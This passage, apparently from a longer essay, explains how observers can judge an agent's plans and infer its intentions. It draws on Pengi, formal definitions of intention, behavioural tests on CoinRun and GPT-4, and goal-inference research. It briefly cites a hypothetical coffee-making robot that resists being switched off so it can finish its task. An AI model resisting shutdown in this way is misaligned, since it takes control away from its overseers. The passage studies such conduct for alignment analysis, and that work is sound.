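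### Acting well without a plan

Some systems can act competently without passing any of these tests. The best-known example is Pengi, a program that plays the video game Pengo. Spector's *Situated Activity* describes a game in which the player moves a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide. The maze keeps changing, so a long list of moves would soon be out of date.

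*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that carries out "complex, apparently planful activity" without needing an explicit model of the world. The program continually decides what to do based on what is happening at that moment. It represents things by their relation to the penguin and to what the penguin is doing, such as the bee that is chasing it, rather than by fixed coordinates or names.

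A program with three separate rules could make the penguin run behind a block, turn and kick the block into a bee. The rules are to run from a bee that is close, to turn when a block is between the penguin and the bee, and to kick a block that is lined up with a bee. Each move creates the situation that triggers the next. An observer might say that the penguin planned an ambush, but nothing in the program represents the ambush as a whole. Agre and Chapman claimed that this kind of improvisation is more basic than planning, and that AI researchers had been too quick to explain organised behaviour by plans. They didn't deny that people make plans. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman goes further, saying that plans are not necessary for activity, or even necessarily useful.

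The Sokoban results don't refute this, because they show only that one network learned to plan in a game where a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable and the solution may take dozens of steps. In Pengo, the best move depends much more on what the bees have just done. A network trained on Pengo might never develop anything like a path channel, and failing to find one wouldn't show that the network played badly.

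The three-rule program has no plan, so marking it down for an incomplete one would be a mistake. A judge has to assess its policy, which means looking at what it does in each kind of situation and how well that works. The judge could run the program through thousands of mazes, count how often the penguin survives, and look for situations where the rules fail. For example, if the penguin always turns to face a bee when a block is between them, a second bee could catch it from behind.

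Testing a policy this way makes its failures harder to foresee. A judge who decodes the Sokoban network's plan may be able to see a fatal push coming and stop it, but can predict a failure of the three-rule program only by simulating the game or by having seen the same situation before. No finite set of trials covers every maze, so a rare failure may go unnoticed until it happens. Testing does, however, avoid the risk of misreading a decoded plan.

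## Inferring intentions from behaviour

Researchers could read the Sokoban network's plan because they had access to its internal activity. An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour has to infer the agent's goal and how it intends to achieve it before judging its plan.

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a parcel to a ward at night. It can take a quick corridor, take a slow one or stay where it is. Delivering the parcel adds 10 to its score. Taking the quick corridor subtracts 1, taking the slow one subtracts 3 and staying put subtracts nothing. The robot knows that taking the quick corridor will wake a patient, but this doesn't affect its score. It takes the quick corridor, delivers the parcel and wakes the patient. Did it intend both to deliver the parcel and to wake the patient?

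In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some other action at least as good for the agent as the one it chose. The table applies this test to the robot.

| What the robot does | Value as things are | Value if the patient wakes anyway | Value if the parcel arrives anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
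| Takes the quick corridor | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Takes the slow corridor | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stays put | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The robot didn't intend to wake the patient, because the quick corridor would still be its best choice if the patient were going to wake anyway. It did intend to deliver the parcel, because if the parcel were going to arrive anyway, the robot would do better by staying put.

The verdict can be the same for a robot that scores plans lower if they wake a patient. Suppose waking one lowers a plan's value by 1.5. The quick corridor is then worth 7.5, which still beats 7 for the slow one. If the patient would wake either way, the quick corridor is still worth 7.5 and the slow one only 5.5. The quick corridor is better in both cases, so the robot woke the patient knowingly but not intentionally.

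That doesn't excuse the robot's plan. The test covers what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends, and the hospital can object to those too.

### The formal definition

The test develops an idea from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Both definitions assume an agent with a causal model of its situation and a utility for each way things could turn out. In Ward and colleagues' version, an agent following policy $\pi$ intends a set of outcomes if they belong to a set $Y$ for which some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies:

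$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\bigl[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\bigr]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ still turned out as they would have under $\pi$. $W$ specifies the circumstances in which those outcomes are guaranteed. No smaller $Y$ or $W$ may satisfy the inequality.

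The definition uses sets because an agent may have several reasons for one action. Suppose the robot carries two parcels, each worth 10, and making the trip subtracts 1, so the trip is worth 19. If one parcel is going to arrive anyway, staying put is worth only 10, so neither delivery satisfies the definition by itself. If both are going to arrive anyway, staying put is worth 20, so the robot intends both deliveries. $Y$ must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects. Guaranteeing both the deliveries and the waking would also make staying put worthwhile, but guaranteeing the deliveries is enough.

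The answer also depends on which alternatives the judge considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. If the judge compares the robot's quick corridor only with the slow one, the delivery fails the test, because the quick corridor still comes out ahead, 9 to 7. That comparison explains why the robot chose this corridor, but not why it made the trip. A judge who wants to know the goal should include doing nothing among the alternatives.

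Ward and colleagues identify the particular outcome an agent intends differently from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who first find the variables the agent intends to affect and then pick the best values it thinks possible. Suppose a video app's algorithm scores points when a user watches, and scores most when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition, the algorithm intends only the viewing that occurs when the user falls asleep, although it can't cause the user to fall asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the viewing that its choice of videos brings about, which is a more natural answer. They prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that, according to its own model of the world, its decision causes.

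### Means and side effects

In a well-known example from his 1987 book, Bratman compares two wartime pilots who each plan a bombing raid that they expect to kill children. One wants the deaths to terrorise the population into surrender. The other wants to destroy a munitions factory, and the children are in a school next door. Bratman argues that only the first pilot intends the deaths, because only he has to work out how to make sure they happen and reject options that would prevent them. Ward and colleagues' test gives the same result, because if the children were going to die anyway, the first pilot would have no reason to fly, but the second would still have to destroy the factory.

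Other cases are less clear. In one that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches the five. If the causal model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only one variable for both, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of variables. They think the single variable is appropriate if the person can't imagine the man surviving.

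This gives too much freedom to someone who wants to defend a plan. Suppose the robot sounds its horn so that a patient will get up and open a door. The robot intends to wake the patient, but in a model with a separate variable for lost sleep, the lost sleep counts as a side effect. The hospital has the same reason to object whichever model the judge uses.

### Assembling the plan

A judge can recover part of the agent's plan by applying the test to intermediate outcomes. Suppose the fire door is locked, and the robot can call the porter to unlock it, then drive through and deliver the parcel. The call leaves an entry in the porter's log. Calling and driving each subtract 1 from the plan's value, and delivery adds 10, so the whole trip is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Driving to the door without calling is worth −1, and staying put is worth 0.

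| What happens anyway | Best alternative | Its value | Did the robot intend this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is unlocked | Drive without calling | 9 | Yes |
| The parcel arrives | Stay put | 10 | Yes |
| The log has a new entry | Stay put | 0 | No |

The causal model puts the intended outcomes in order: the robot calls the porter, gets the door unlocked, and delivers the parcel. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. The log entry isn't on such a path, because nothing the robot values depends on it.

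The judge can now check each link, as a program did for the block-stacking plan. If the porter opens only the main entrance after ten at night, the call won't get the fire door unlocked. Like the mail-file plan, the chain then makes sense given what the robot believes but fails in the actual hospital. The judge can also look for a more efficient chain, or for a step that breaks a rule. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-making robot that intends to get beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off before the coffee is ready. The owner may be happy with the coffee but not with resisting shutdown as a means of making it.

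The chain is not a full plan, because it contains the outcomes the robot is relying on but not the movements that produce them. The judge still has to check that the robot can make those movements in time. Sometimes the test also misses the end of the chain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job each add 10 to her utility and studying subtracts 1, so studying gives her a total of 19.

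If she would get good grades without studying, she would also get the job, and not studying would be worth 20. If she would get only the job, not studying would be worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to remove her reason to study, so the job counts as unintended, although it is half of what she wants. Ward and colleagues keep the requirement for the smallest possible set, so their definition gives the same answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can avoid this result by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades, but a judge would need to know that the variable was missing.

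### Testing agents by changing the situation

An observer usually doesn't know an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. If a nurse has already delivered the parcel and the robot stays put, that is evidence that the robot intended to deliver it. If the patient is already awake and the robot still takes the quick corridor, it probably didn't intend to wake the patient. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that makes the best choice in every altered situation and breaks ties in a particular way.

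Ward and colleagues apply this definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it ran there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect the coin, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to do so. A complete test would also cover combinations of outcomes, but they say checking every combination is infeasible.

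Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. In another test, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It dropped hints, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana but not when the user mentioned an apple.

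A third test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text because it intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

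The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. An experimenter could separate the two effects by having the user write "I don't know how to make C-4". If GPT-4 refused that request too, the name probably caused the refusal. The ambulance test needs a similar control, because an approaching ambulance also makes it safer to give advice about aspirin. These demonstrations used an old model and showed one exchange for each condition, so they illustrate the method but don't establish what current models intend.

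Cano Córdoba's thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures the evidence for intention by degrees, so that investigators can assess an autonomous system after it has caused harm. It defines *agency* as how much the agent could change the probability of an event, and the *intention quotient* as how close its behaviour came to making the event as likely as possible. If the robot could have set the chance of waking the patient anywhere from 10% to 90% and set it at 70%, its agency is 0.8 and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8, or 0.75.

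A high quotient in a single case can't distinguish a means from a side effect. In the original example, the quick corridor is certain to wake the patient and the other options prevent it, so the quotient for waking the patient is 1, just as it would be for a robot that wanted to wake them. Comparing several situations helps, because if the robot takes the quietest route whenever it is also the fastest, the quotient for waking patients will be low in those cases. Cano Córdoba's method likewise generates alternative scenarios and compares the agent's behaviour across them.

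### Commitment and the intentional stance

Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts and distinguish it from an intention for the future. On Bratman's account, an agent that intends to deliver a parcel at noon is already committed at nine, and that commitment guides what it plans in between. A robot that recalculated everything each second and happened to choose the quick corridor every time could pass Ward and colleagues' test without any such commitment. They reply that they capture commitment because the agent chooses a whole policy, which covers its later decisions. But Bratman wanted to explain when an agent should keep its choice and when it should reopen it, and a policy chosen once at the start doesn't address this. The test also needs a complete policy to compare with the alternatives, so it is harder to apply to a partial plan, such as one that leaves the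 choice of corridor open.

The behavioural test has more in common with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. To take this stance is to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this with chess programs, whose moves would be very hard to predict from the code. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in enough detail really has beliefs and desires.

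Neither approach requires the agent to represent a plan. A thermostat passes the behavioural test for intending to keep a room warm, because it would turn the heating off if the room were warm anyway. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents. An observer can therefore identify an intended outcome without finding a plan to judge. Taking the intentional stance also means assuming that the agent acts sensibly, which is a problem when the judge is trying to find out whether it does.

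### Bad plans that look like good ones

Suppose the robot drives to Ward 4. Its plan is excellent if its goal is to reach Ward 4, but bad if its goal is to reach Ward 6 and it has the wrong map. As in the mail-file case, an observer who assumes the plan is good will infer a goal that fits the behaviour, and so will approve almost any plan.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which measures what it wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The policy alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

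The table gives four descriptions of the robot in the first example. All of them predict that it will take the quick corridor, and that it will stay put if the parcel is already on the ward.

| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Deliveries, at low cost | It picks the action with the highest value |
| The exact opposite | It picks the action with the lowest value |
| To do whatever it in fact does | It picks the action with the highest value |
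| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule that happens to produce this behaviour |

More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Experiments like Ward and colleagues' have the same problem. If the signs of the robot's values are reversed, the quick corridor is worth −9, the slow one −7 and staying put 0, so a robot that picks the lowest value takes the quick corridor. If the parcel is going to arrive anyway, staying put is worth −10, so the robot stays. It passes the behavioural test for intending the delivery, although by this description it wants delivery least.

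Preferring the simplest description does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing the signs of both adds almost nothing to the program, so the opposite of the sensible description is almost as simple. The last two descriptions in the table are close to the simplest possible, because they add very little to the information that any description needs to generate the agent's behaviour. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design a language that gave the sensible description a very short program.

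They also argue that a sensible description of a person is much more complex than these two, because it has to include the exact size of every bias. They state this as a conjecture and support it with examples. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the sensible description still has an opposite that is about as simple.

Nobody watching the robot would seriously think that it hates deliveries and is perfectly bad at avoiding them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer rejects this idea because of assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. They call these *normative assumptions* and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Dennett might reply that if two descriptions predict all the same behaviour, there may be no further fact about which is right. That is hard to accept when an assistant has to decide whether to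 help the robot reach the ward or keep it away.

Evidence from inside the agent can help show what it intends. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. The action is the same, but she calculates from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. An observer who could inspect the calculation might be able to tell which she was doing, if they correctly understood what its parts represented. The same condition applied when the Sokoban researchers read arrows from a network.

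### Inferring goals from failed plans

In practice, an observer can assume that the agent is trying to reach some goal and that its planning has limits of a particular kind. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a program that does this. It models an agent that searches for a plan until it runs out of effort, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again. During the search, the agent chooses which state $s$ to explore next with a probability that depends on the goal $g$:

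$$P(s) \propto e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$$

Here $f$ is the cost of reaching the state plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and $\gamma$ controls how random the search is. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent is about 7.4 times as likely to explore a state with an estimated total cost of 4 as one with a cost of 6. The observer's program keeps many hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predict what the agent does next.

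One of their examples is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. The agent uses a key on a door that brings it nearer to the blue gem, when it should first have collected two other keys, and as a result it can never reach the gem. An observer who assumed perfect planning would rule out the blue gem as the agent's goal, since an agent that wanted it and planned well wouldn't have wasted the key.

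Suppose instead that a short-sighted agent would open that door 30% of the time if it wanted the blue gem, and 5% of the time if it wanted either of the others. If all three goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it wants the blue gem is now:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05} = 0.75$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program also infers that the agent's goal is the blue gem. It can therefore attribute the agent's behaviour to a bad plan for that goal, rather than to a different goal that the plan would suit.

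In a pilot study, eight people watched ten recorded attempts, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with only 0.51 for another program. That program assumed that agents know the best action but sometimes slip at random, so it could treat turning back for a forgotten key as just another slip. The sample was small, and a program that matches human judgements can still be wrong, since people may share a mistaken view of how others plan.

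The accuracy results are more mixed. After a quarter of the agent's actions in the gem maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, against 44% for a version of the rival program that had access to all the recorded attempts in advance. After three-quarters, the rival led by 80% to 74%. In a computer-security task with 20 possible goals, the rival did better throughout, although its advance information would not be available in practice.

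Many of the attempts also came from simulated agents that planned exactly as the program assumed. When these agents gave up searching much sooner than the program assumed, its accuracy in the maze fell from 73% to 53% after three-quarters of the actions. Guessing would give 33%. On attempts by five real people, the program was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a task of spelling words with blocks. This suggests the program's assumption about planning is reasonable for people solving small puzzles.

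The program is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it makes the kind of assumption they argue is necessary. Its success with people is evidence that this assumption is useful. But the program chooses from a short list of goals, so if the agent wanted something else, such as to explore the maze, the program would still conclude that it wanted a gem. The failures in these tests also came from searching too little, not from false beliefs like the mail-file user's, so an observer would need a different model for a robot with an old map.

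A judge who has inferred a goal this way should include that uncertainty in the verdict on the plan. With the numbers above, there is a 75% chance that the agent had a bad plan for the blue gem, and a 25% chance that it wanted another gem and its plan may still work. A judge who can intervene could test this by giving the agent two more keys, because an agent that wants the blue gem should then go and get it. Similarly, if the robot heading for Ward 4 turns round when somebody gives it a correct map, it was probably trying to reach Ward 6.
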